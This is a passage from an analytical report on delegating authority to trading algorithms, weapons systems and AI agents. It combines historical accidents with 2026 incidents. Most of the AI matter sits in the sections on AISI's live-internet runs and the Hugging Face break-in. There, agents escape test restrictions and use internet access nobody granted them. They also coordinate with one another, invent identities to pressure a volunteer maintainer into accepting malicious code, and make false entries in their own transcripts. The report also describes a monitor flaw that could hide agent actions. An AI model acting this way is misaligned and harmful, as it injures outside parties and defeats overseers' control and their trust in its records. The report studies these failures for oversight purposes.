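In Payne's simulation, GPT-5.2 passed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. This ought to worry anyone who wants to automate decisions that people have too little time to make. The comparison isn't exact, because a deadline in the simulation is a final turn after which the losing side can't recover, whereas an incoming missile leaves only seconds to think. Payne also notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features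 of those scenarios may explain some of the difference.

A simulated crisis leaves out much of what has made leaders cautious. Nobody dies, and a model may treat it as a strategy game. Every one of Payne's games ended with a winner, but a real nuclear war could ruin both countries. The models had no generals who might refuse an order, no allies to consult, no voters to answer to and no wait while a subordinate checked whether a report was true. People playing the same game might also use nuclear weapons more readily than real leaders do, and Payne had no human players for comparison.

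The simulation also gives the models more authority than any government is known to have offered an AI model. A more likely use is an agent that recommends options to a commander. The risk then depends on how often the commander accepts a bad recommendation, and measuring that would require a different experiment with human participants.

### Larger token budgets

The effect of giving an agent more compute is easier to measure. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An agent starts with access to part of the network and has to take over the rest in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

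Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In April 2026 it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, each with a budget of up to 100 million tokens. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. Mythos Preview's average progress was still improving at 100 million tokens, so a larger budget would probably have helped.

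The same pattern appeared in AISI's narrower tests, in which an agent has to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system.

| What AISI measured | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Length of task that the best models complete 80% of the time | About 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens | About 14 hours at 50 million |
| The same measure for one recent model | About 40 minutes at 2.5 million | About 4 hours at 50 million |
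| Hard tasks, as a share of all tasks | Unsolved at 10 million | About 8% first solved at up to 50 million |

The lengths are the time a human expert would need. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because the longest task in the suite took 12 hours as of May 2026, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The figure probably comes from extending a curve beyond the tasks AISI had set. The direction of the effect is much better established, since AISI gave the same models the same tasks and changed only how long they could work.

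*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) explains how the agents used such large token budgets. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when an agent's record of its work grows too long, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary and the agent continues. In the security tests, the agent could also check whether it had completed the task, which let it keep trying after a failure. It had five attempts at each of the 71 narrow tasks, with up to 50 million tokens.

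More compute brings diminishing returns. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, the success rate rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled. For example, if going from 5 to 10 million tokens adds 6 percentage points, the next 6 points require another 10 million tokens and the 6 after that another 20 million.

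Even so, the extra compute was cheap. With a limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, a 14-hour task costs $1,400 in expert time. An agent that succeeded once in ten attempts, at $60 each, would do the same work for $600. Organisations that attack or defend networks therefore have a strong reason to grant large token budgets, which supports the claim that returns lead to grants. Irregular recommends dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This cost per success falls at first as the budget grows, then rises when most of the money goes on attempts that were already hopeless.

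A trading firm may not benefit as much from extra compute. AISI found that it helps most when an agent can check its own work, such as when a program either runs or crashes. It helped little on a set of medical questions where every model stopped improving within the usual budget. A trading agent can test its code immediately, but it can't check a forecast until the market moves, and even then a good forecast may look wrong because of bad luck.

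In these tests, more compute made agents better at causing harm but not more likely to try, because AISI had told them to attack the network. A small token budget could limit what a badly behaved agent can do, since none of these agents could take over The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. That protection weakens as models improve, because newer models often need fewer tokens for the same task. With a limit of 100 million tokens, a later version of Mythos Preview completed the network attack in 6 of 10 attempts, twice as many as the April version.

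The simulated networks were also easy targets because they were small, nobody was defending them, and the agent faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. A real company might disconnect the agent after its first few million tokens, making the rest of its token budget useless.

### Tests on the live internet

In July 2026, AISI ran seven models 122 times on two of its simulated networks and gave the agents access to the open internet so they could download tools. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found no resulting harm.

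In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several identities to pressure the volunteer who had to approve the change, but the volunteer refused. In other cases, agents contacted strangers or left material that later agents found and used. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered the Mythos case its clearest example of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions.

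AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, as it normally did to find out how capable a model was. In some runs, mistakes in the instructions made it seem that the agent had to go beyond the task to succeed. These mistakes can't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also went beyond the task in some runs with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and AISI isn't sure how far they understood that the people were real.

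Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions belonged to one long effort by a single agent, and some later agents reused what it had left behind. The runs therefore weren't independent, and the 21% shouldn't be read as the chance that Mythos 5 misbehaves. The other five models took no such actions in 44 runs, but this is only partly reassuring, since a model that misbehaved in 6% of its runs would still have about a 7% chance of completing 44 without an incident.

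AISI has since reported similar behaviour in simulations, where an agent can't reach real people. In September, it found that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier, less capable OpenAI models.

The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI staff noticed only on the 28th, when a general security system flagged unusual traffic. They then stopped every run within about an hour. Nobody was watching the agents' actions as they happened, so AISI had a human on the loop only in a very loose sense. It has since decided to monitor agents while they work and to make researchers justify internet access each time.

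### From a test to a trading desk or command post

AISI's July runs, in which agents had network access, are the strongest experimental evidence that giving an agent a resource can raise risk. An agent on a closed network might have tried the same things, but it couldn't have contacted a stranger. The token-budget tests show that compute makes an agent more capable of harm. The evidence on autonomy is weaker than the evidence on network access or compute, because none of these experiments compared agents that needed approval with otherwise identical agents that didn't.

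Conditions on a trading desk differ from those in the tests in ways that could make an agent safer or more dangerous. A bank would keep the safety filters on, limit the size of each order and give the agent a job it could do. In the tests, AISI's agents sometimes faced a task that appeared impossible within the rules, and the models in Alpha Arena could bet almost everything they had. But a bank would also run its agents far more often than any researcher has. If an agent makes a serious unauthorised move once in 100,000 tasks, 122 test runs will almost certainly miss it, while a bank that runs 1,000 tasks a day can expect one about every 100 days. A bad trade also does more damage with $10 million than with $10,000.

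In a command post, an agent would also face an enemy trying to fool it. Payne's models could deceive each other about their intentions, but neither could fake a radar signal or take over the other's software. An agent that behaves well with accurate data could still attack the wrong target if given false data. But an officer who knows the area may spot a false report that the agent would accept, and the war games had no such officer. The volunteer who turned down Mythos 5's code is a small, real example of a human check on an agent.

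Researchers could run a better, fairly simple experiment on autonomy by giving identical agents identical simulated trading accounts, making a randomly chosen half ask a person before each trade, and counting how often agents in each group broke their limits. With 1,000 runs in each group, they could distinguish a 3% failure rate from a 1% rate. If each run cost $10, AISI's average, the tokens would cost about $20,000, though the people approving the trades would probably cost more.

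## Accidents and what they cost

Accidents show what happens when a system with real authority fails outside a laboratory. For each accident, the useful facts are what the owner allowed the system to do, what the owner hoped to gain, how long the system took to stop, and who bore the losses. The best-documented accidents in trading and defence predate today's AI agents and involved ordinary software. They are still relevant to delegation because the owners had let that software trade or identify targets faster than people could check its work.

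### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered in little more than half an hour, an event now known as the flash crash. Staff of the CFTC and SEC, which regulate futures and shares in the United States, wrote the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). In *The Flash Crash* (2010), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the report's main findings and add their own analysis of the trading records.

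At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. It used an algorithm that targeted sales equal to 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale was going.

That rule works well when heavy trading means that many people want to buy. On 6 May, much of the trading came from high-speed firms selling contracts to one another because they didn't want to keep them. In the worst 15 seconds or so, these firms traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to official figures in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. These trades counted as volume, which made the algorithm sell faster. In a market that trades 10,000 contracts a minute, it would aim to sell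 900 in the next minute. If trading rose eightfold, it would aim to sell 7,200, even if no new buyers had arrived.

The futures fell 5.1% in 13 minutes. By then, buyers' standing orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day, and the exchange's computers automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then rose. The algorithm still had about 40,000 contracts left to sell, so the fall seems to have ended because of the pause rather than because the selling had finished.

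The pause covered only the futures. Many individual shares kept falling, and between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Many of these were small investors' orders. The exchanges later cancelled these trades, but an investor who had sold at a 55% discount had to accept the loss. The people who lost most had no part in the fund's decision to use the algorithm or in the high-speed firms' decisions to automate.

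The fund company had sold 75,000 contracts in a day once before, using human traders and algorithms that considered price and time as well as volume. That sale took more than five hours, while the one on 6 May took about 20 minutes. Accident reports offer no closer comparison of the same job done with more and less human involvement, but it is imperfect because markets were already unusually volatile on 6 May.

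The cause is also in dispute. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-speed firms didn't cause the crash but made it worse by trading ahead of slower participants and selling what they held when buyers were scarce. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large fake sell orders that they said had contributed to the crash. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and placing fake orders. If several algorithms and a manipulator contributed, nobody can say how much of the damage came from the fund company giving authority to its own algorithm.

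### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million from about 45 minutes of unintended trading. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how it happened.

Knight used an automated router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The router still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the part of the code that signaled to this function when an order was complete, and didn't retest the function.

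In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to let its customers take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, due to start on 1 August. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on the old function. A technician copied the code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked. When the programme started, orders sent to the eighth server set off the old function, which kept buying and selling because its check for when to stop no longer worked. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

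Knight had people on the loop, but they couldn't tell what they were seeing. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails about the error, but nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior employees saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. That limit wasn't connected to anything that could block an order, and the monitoring screen didn't display it. Technicians then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers send unwanted orders too. Knight had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

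The shareholders bore most of the loss. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that the loss brought the firm close to bankruptcy, and Knight merged with another trading firm in July 2013. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume, so some other traders paid too much and some got a bargain.

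The Knight accident doesn't fit well with the model of a firm deciding alone, in which a firm takes good care to prevent losses that it would bear itself. That incentive doesn't help much if nobody has thought of the loss. According to the SEC, a written procedure for double-checking the installation could have prevented the accident. The check would have taken a second technician perhaps an hour. Knight had a strong financial reason to do it, and regulators already required brokers to have controls against erroneous orders. But Knight apparently didn't realise that the router could fail in this way, since its reviews had never considered the possibility.

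The case is also weak evidence that returns can shorten testing. The SEC approved the exchange's programme on 3 July, less than a month before it began, and Knight started installing its code on 27 July. A broker that wasn't ready on the first day would have missed some business. But the SEC blamed missing controls and procedures, not haste, and Knight could have copied the files wrongly even with a year to prepare.

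### Patriot missiles in Iraq

The Patriot is an American air defence system that can shoot down aircraft and ballistic missiles. Fox News reports that Patriot crews shot down two friendly fighters, one British and one American, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Three airmen died. The system had classified one aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar and the other as a ballistic missile.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, investigated Patriot's performance. Its full report is classified, but the public summary describes a system that ran largely automatically, with operators trained to trust the software. The benefit of this design was a fast response to ballistic missiles. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused any damage or deaths.

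Hardly anything else in the sky was hostile. Allied aircraft flew 41,000 missions over the same period. If the system mistook one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile, an error rate invented for illustration, it would raise 41 false alarms for nine real attacks, and most of its warnings would be wrong. In a war with 1,000 incoming missiles and 1,000 friendly flights, the same system would raise one false alarm for 1,000 real attacks, and trusting it would be sensible. The Defense Science Board concluded that the automatic approach suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for Iraq, and it recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

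Investigators disagreed about how much the aircraft was to blame. US Central Command, quoted in Aviation Week's *Aerospace Daily & Defense Report*, blamed the British fighter's transponder, a device that identifies an aircraft as friendly. It found that the Patriot crew had fired in perceived self-defence and within the rules. The Defense Science Board agreed that the identification equipment had performed very poorly, but also faulted the software, the displays and the weak links between Patriot batteries and other radars.

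In the British case, having people decide whether to fire didn't save the aircraft. A person who gets nearly all their information from the machine can do little to catch its mistakes. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) cites an Army briefing which found that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft. Adding an approval step would have achieved little without better training and information.

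People also attack their own side by mistake without automation. In a third incident, Patriot mistakenly tracked an American fighter, and the pilot attacked the Patriot's radar, believing it was an enemy missile site. The fair comparison for an automated weapon is a tired crew with a few seconds to decide.

Even the strong incentive to prevent friendly fire didn't get the identification equipment fixed. The equipment had also done badly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board said it was puzzled that a lasting solution had never attracted enough support. The Army may have found it hard to justify spending money on a failure that had appeared in exercises but hadn't yet killed anyone in this war.

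### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to find out what the models could do, but it meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. From 8 July, agents got round both restrictions.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of them had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, so they looked for other ways to get a passing score. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

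METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but METR says nothing important to the conclusions was removed without disclosure. METR took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 by its own estimate.

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to Dubach, and disclosed the break-in three days later without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July because of what agents were doing to its own systems, and OpenAI connected them to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July. By then, its agents had been reaching the internet for 12 days.

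OpenAI had several earlier chances to act. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and gaining internet access they weren't allowed to have. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. In early July agents overloaded an internal service until it failed, and responders discovered that someone or something had taken control of it. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed hacking tests on 7 July, one day before the trouble began again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

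The agents had copied some of Hugging Face's private code and data, and the company had to investigate the break-in. It had reported the attack to law enforcement before OpenAI came forward. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive as believing that OpenAI had no malicious intent, though liability remained unresolved. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its own customers' data.

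The attack arose outside trading and defence, in a test OpenAI was running to learn about the model, not to earn money from the agents' work. It is still connected to financial returns, because OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to work well with other agents, qualities customers would pay for. That persistence kept the agents looking for a way round tasks they couldn't complete.

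Some of what happened could also happen at a bank or in an army. A trading firm that gives an agent live prices but no right to place orders relies on a barrier between the two, and OpenAI's agents got through a similar kind of barrier. OpenAI had enough compute to launch tens of thousands of agents, so once one found a way out, many others could use it. The agents also made false entries in about 7% of the transcripts METR checked, though only on a small scale. A firm that reviews an agent's work afterwards needs records that the agent can't alter.

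However, a bank would probably not ask its agents to hack anything, and it would leave the safeguards on. OpenAI says the monitoring it uses for its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. The incident is strong evidence that agents can take access nobody gave them, but weak evidence of how often an agent with an ordinary job would do so. AISI's live-internet tests the same month produced similar behaviour in other agents, so the problem isn't limited to one company's models or mistakes.

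Help Net Security mentions a second break-in, in which agents that hadn't been told to attack anything got into Australian government computers. The break-in involved a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and also had nothing to do with trading or defence. It suggests that a government can be harmed by agents it never deployed. Help Net Security doesn't report the agents' original task, how long they had access or what the incident cost, so the case can't be compared closely with the others.

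### A personal agent on a Pentagon network

The one reported incident involving an AI agent on a military network may not have happened as described. International Business Times UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* summarises a WIRED investigation published on 29 October 2026. The investigation alleges that a contractor for the consulting firm Accenture connected a personal Claude Code account to a live Pentagon system that several intelligence agencies used. The contractor's own login reportedly gave the agent administrator rights. The agent ran for about two months and appears to have sent passwords and a map of the Pentagon's unclassified network to an outside website.

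Accenture says the allegations "were thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit". It has not said who investigated them or whether it denies that the agent was connected. The Pentagon declined to comment on the systems. There is no public evidence that anyone misused the information or that the agent reached a classified network.

If the allegation is true, one worker gave this agent its authority without any decision by the Pentagon, presumably to write code faster. That motive is plausible, since an official complained that GenAI.mil could do much less than a personal Claude account. Like the trader who switches off approvals to earn a bonus, the worker would bear only a small part of any loss. Official policy on autonomy has little effect on an agent that officials don't know about. The agent also wouldn't have needed much compute to do serious damage, because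 the contractor's login already gave access to the system.

### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face. It then slowed work on other models. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that the company was pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety. OpenAI said its pause in reinforcement learning for models it planned to release lasted two weeks. It restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August.

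In September another research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. Training resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Norwegian outlet Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* instead links the pause to agents that had exceeded their instructions on US government websites over the summer. OpenAI disclosed those incidents only hours before announcing the pause, so both they and the September incident may have contributed.

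During the 11 days, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its test environments. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses, which OpenAI fixed before it restarted training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company also barred the models from the internet and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. An earlier review by METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI says it has repaired every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers haven't checked the repairs.

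OpenAI can now also stop a model faster. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes a central system that halts a model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A faster switch wouldn't have helped in July, when OpenAI lost 12 days because it hadn't understood what was happening. A second model now monitors every frontier model during training and can trigger a halt itself, which may be the more important change. OpenAI says this monitor caught the September incident.

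Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted external hacking tests after its models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei said no safety incident was behind this longer delay, so it isn't evidence that accidents slow development.

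OpenAI's two announced pauses lasted 25 days in total, and neither was a complete halt. By December, OpenAI was giving more developers and businesses access to its Astra models, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. The accidents seem to have limited what OpenAI lets its models access during training more than they slowed the company down.

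There is little sign that military customers slowed their adoption of AI agents. Army Cyber Command was still expanding its use of them in October, when the accidents were well known. The US Army's earlier request for ECHOTRIBBLE is not evidence of how the Army reacted, because it came five days before OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack.

The evidence from finance is mixed. Jane Street's reported contract with Crusoe dates from September, during the pauses, but chips for forecasting prices have little to do with agents that escape from tests. Goldman Sachs limited coding tools and JPMorgan limited outside agents partly because of risk, but also for commercial reasons. Customers also had less reason than OpenAI to stop, since the July attack had caused them no losses and involved a model they couldn't buy.

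### What the cases leave out

| Accident | What the system could do | Return the owner wanted | Time to stop | Who bore the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 2010 | Sell $4.1 billion of futures at any price | A fast sale with little work for traders | 13 minutes, in the futures market | Investors who sold near the bottom |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Send orders to exchanges with no overall limit | Customers' business in a new programme | About 45 minutes | Mostly Knight's shareholders |
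| Patriot, 2003 | Classify targets and guide the decision to fire | Stopping missiles within minutes | A second shooting came about 11 days after the first | Three airmen |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Run code in a closed test, then reach the internet without permission | A measure of hacking ability | 5 days until the victim cut access, 12 until OpenAI understood | Hugging Face, and OpenAI through lost training time |
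| Pentagon network, 2026 (disputed) | Administer a live, unclassified system | Probably faster coding | About two months | Potentially the Pentagon |

Only the flash crash ended automatically, and only in one market. In the other cases, people had to notice the problem before they could stop it, and at Knight their first attempt made it worse. These cases support the British regulators' concern about weak monitoring more than a general demand for human approval, and they also count against relying on a kill switch alone.

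These accidents became public because they were too large or too strange to keep quiet, and investigating them often uncovered smaller ones. Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise. It fixed that system without checking whether other systems could fail in similar ways. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack likewise revealed the warnings in May and June. Many firms must have had near misses that never led to an investigation. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, and wants AI companies to track them systematically. A complete public list would still omit classified accidents, which may include the most serious military ones.

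Patriot is the only case here with a published count of how often nothing went wrong, and it works out to one friendly aircraft shot down for every 20,500 missions. No such figure exists for trading systems like Knight's. Suppose that 20 similar firms had each used an automated router for ten years and only Knight had a disaster. Each firm's yearly chance of disaster would be 1 in 200, and a $460 million loss would have an expected cost of $2.3 million a year. With five firms, the expected cost would be $9.2 million a year. A large broker could earn more than either amount from automation, so Knight's loss doesn't prove that automating its orders was a bad bet, even though it nearly destroyed the firm.

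The calculation isn't possible yet for AI agents. About 700 of the tens of thousands of agents in OpenAI's tests joined the attack, but they were recruiting and helping one another, so dividing the two numbers wouldn't give the failure rate of an agent working alone.

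## Rules that change what delegation pays

If returns drive delegation, a rule that changes those returns should change how much is delegated. Trading rules have changed several times since 2010, and economists got an unusually clear before-and-after comparison from a rule change at one stock exchange. They have much less to study in defence, because states mostly write their own rules and can rewrite them.

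### Removing the prize for being first

The race for trading speed depends on exchanges processing messages one at a time. Budish and colleagues proposed *frequent batch auctions* instead, in which an exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them together at a single price.

Suppose a firm is offering shares at 100 pence when public news makes them worth 101. In a batch auction, the firm can cancel its offer until the end of the interval. A rival that is 10 microseconds faster benefits only if the news arrives in the last 10 microseconds of a 100,000-microsecond interval, which happens about one time in 10,000. If the firm misses the deadline, all the rivals that want its shares bid against each other in the same auction. A bid of 100 pence loses to one of 100.5, and the bidding pushes the price to about 101, which leaves almost no profit.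 The slides of *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate* describe this as a change from competition on speed to competition on price.

A *speed bump* is a delay that an exchange adds on purpose. An asymmetric speed bump can hold up orders that would trade against a posted quote but let cancellations through immediately, which gives the quoting firm a head start. A symmetric one delays every message equally, so the fastest firm's message still arrives first.

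Laboratory markets support this reasoning. In *Experiments in high-frequency trading* (2019), participants could pay for a faster connection to the exchange. They spent less on speed under batch auctions than under continuous trading, and transaction costs were lower. In *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?*, Khapko and Zoican found that asymmetric speed bumps reduced spending on speed by only 20% on average, while symmetric ones made no difference.

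Regulators can also block such designs. In 2017 the Chicago Stock Exchange proposed a delay for orders that trade against quotes, but the SEC didn't approve it. Greenwich Associates, a consultancy, attributes this mainly to US rules that would have protected the exchange's quotes even though the exchange discriminated against some of the traders who wanted to use them.

### Taiwan's switch to continuous trading

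Until March 2020, the Taiwan Stock Exchange was the only large exchange that relied mainly on batch auctions, which it held every five seconds. On 23 March it switched to continuous trading, which created the conditions for traders to compete on speed.

Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, compared the exchange's 100 largest stocks with similar stocks in South Korea, where the trading rules hadn't changed. They used data from November 2019 to January 2020 and from May to July 2020, leaving out the period around the switch because the new COVID-19 pandemic was disrupting markets.

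| Measure | Change in Taiwan relative to Korea |
|---|---|
| Quoting firms' losses from price moves just after a trade | +36.4% |
| What quoting firms keep after those losses | −10.9% |
| Gap between the best posted buying and selling prices | +13.3% |
| Cost that investors actually paid to trade | +5.1% |
| Trading volume | +5.8% |
| Volatility | +5.4% |

Quoting firms lost more to traders with better timing and widened the gap between their buying and selling prices to compensate, roughly as the speed-race model predicts. In the least-traded third of the stocks, where races are probably rarer, investors' costs and trading volume didn't change significantly.

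The estimate of investors' costs is less reliable than the estimate of quoting firms' losses. Investors' cost is by definition the sum of the first two rows, the loss and the remainder. Before the switch, the average loss was 4.66 hundredths of a percent of a trade's value and the remainder was 17.73. A 36.4% rise in the loss adds 1.7 and a 10.9% fall in the remainder removes 1.9, so costs should have fallen slightly, not risen by the estimated 5.1%. The unadjusted averages do add up and show a rise of about 5%, but they don't account for the pandemic.

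The trading firm Citadel Securities studied the same switch and reached the opposite conclusion. Its *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reports that the number of shares on offer more than doubled and the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed. The firm also found more stable prices, according to The Trade. Citadel Securities makes its money in continuous markets, so it has an interest in this result. Indriawan and colleagues also had the advantage of a comparison with Korea.

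Neither study shows whether auctions every tenth of a second would work better than continuous trading, because Taiwan's auctions were 50 times slower than that. They may have been too slow. *Call auction frequency and market quality* (Twu and Wang, 2018) found that the market improved when Taiwan cut the time between auctions from 25 seconds to five over the period 2010 to 2014.

The 5.8% rise in volume helps explain why exchanges rarely choose auctions. Exchanges earn fees on trades, including those that come from sniping, and also make money by selling fast connections. When Indriawan and colleagues wrote, Cboe was the only US exchange operator with permission to run batch auctions for shares. It planned to hold them alongside continuous trading on one of its smaller exchanges.

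The Taiwan study is moderate evidence that traders respond when a rule rewards speed. It has no data on how much they spent on faster equipment or whether they gave their software new authority. Software can submit orders to a five-second auction as easily as to a continuous market, and if auctions ran every tenth of a second, a person would have far too little time to approve each order. Batch auctions could therefore end much of the spending on speed while software continues to place orders without human approval.

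### Limits on trading accidents

The rules that followed the 2010 flash crash were mostly designed to limit the size of accidents. The SEC's market access rule, adopted that November, requires brokers to place automatic checks between their trading systems and the exchange. The checks must block orders that exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or whose price or size suggests a mistake. The rule also covers customers who trade through a broker's connection. Some brokers had previously let customers send orders straight to an exchange with no checks.

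The main parts of the rule took effect in 2011, but Knight Capital's account limit still couldn't block orders when its accident happened a year later. The accident cost the firm $460 million, and the SEC fined it $12 million, less than 3% of that loss. If the prospect of such a large loss hadn't made the firm careful, a fine of that size was unlikely to. The rule was useful mainly because it specified which checks firms should install.

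Price bands apply to the whole market. Since 2013, US exchanges have blocked trades at prices too far from a share's average over the previous five minutes. The limit is 5% for most large companies during most of the day. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. Such a band would have stopped the trades at 60% discounts during the flash crash.

The bands triggered 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds on 24 August 2015, after prices fell sharply at the opening. Traders couldn't work out what a fund was worth while some of the shares it held weren't trading, so the pauses may have made prices worse for some funds even as they blocked trades at absurd prices. Exchanges later changed how trading restarts after a pause.

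European Union rules that took effect in January 2018 require firms that trade by algorithm to have a *kill switch*, a way to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. Firms must also test their algorithms and monitor them in real time. A kill switch helps most when a firm recognises the problem quickly, which Knight did not do. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, concluded in 2021 that the rules had broadly met their aims. But it is hard to tell how many accidents the rules prevented, because they applied to every such firm at the same time.

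Such controls only partly stopped a mistaken order at Citigroup in May 2022. A trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's automatic controls blocked $255 billion of it and let the rest through to a selling algorithm. The human check also failed in part, since the trader dismissed a pop-up with 711 warnings and cancelled the order only after the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion. British regulators fined the bank £61.6 million in 2024.

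These rules do much more to limit losses than to make the firm that caused them pay. The firm already bears the direct loss on its own bad trades. A fine goes to the government, so investors who sold at the bottom get nothing. Price bands can even save money for a firm with a faulty algorithm by stopping it from trading at terrible prices.

A good limit may therefore increase delegation while greatly reducing risk. The hypothetical firm that gained $50 million a year from delegating faced a 1% yearly chance of a $10 billion accident, of which it would pay $1 billion. If a limit capped the damage at $100 million, all of which the firm could pay, its expected cost would fall from $10 million a year to $1 million, and it would have even more reason to delegate. Society's expected cost would fall from $100 million a year to $1 million.

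### Agents that trade

These controls apply to an AI agent's orders as they do to any other algorithm's. They work well against an agent that tries to buy a thousand times more than it should. They are much less useful against one that trades on inside information or learns to hold back orders in step with its competitors, because each order can look normal.

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. That December FINRA, which oversees US brokers, warned that AI agents might act without human approval or go beyond the authority their users meant to give them. In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, the Bank deputy governor who called approval of every action unrealistic, raised the possibility of kill switches for AI trading. A kill switch would have to cut off the agent's access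 to its accounts as well as cancel its orders, because an agent left running could send more.

These are mostly warnings and proposals, so they change a firm's expected earnings only if it thinks enforceable rules will follow. They may still matter to a bank's risk department, since a regulator could later ask why the bank ignored them.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon first issued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012 and last revised it in 2023. The directive requires realistic testing and "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces can use them.

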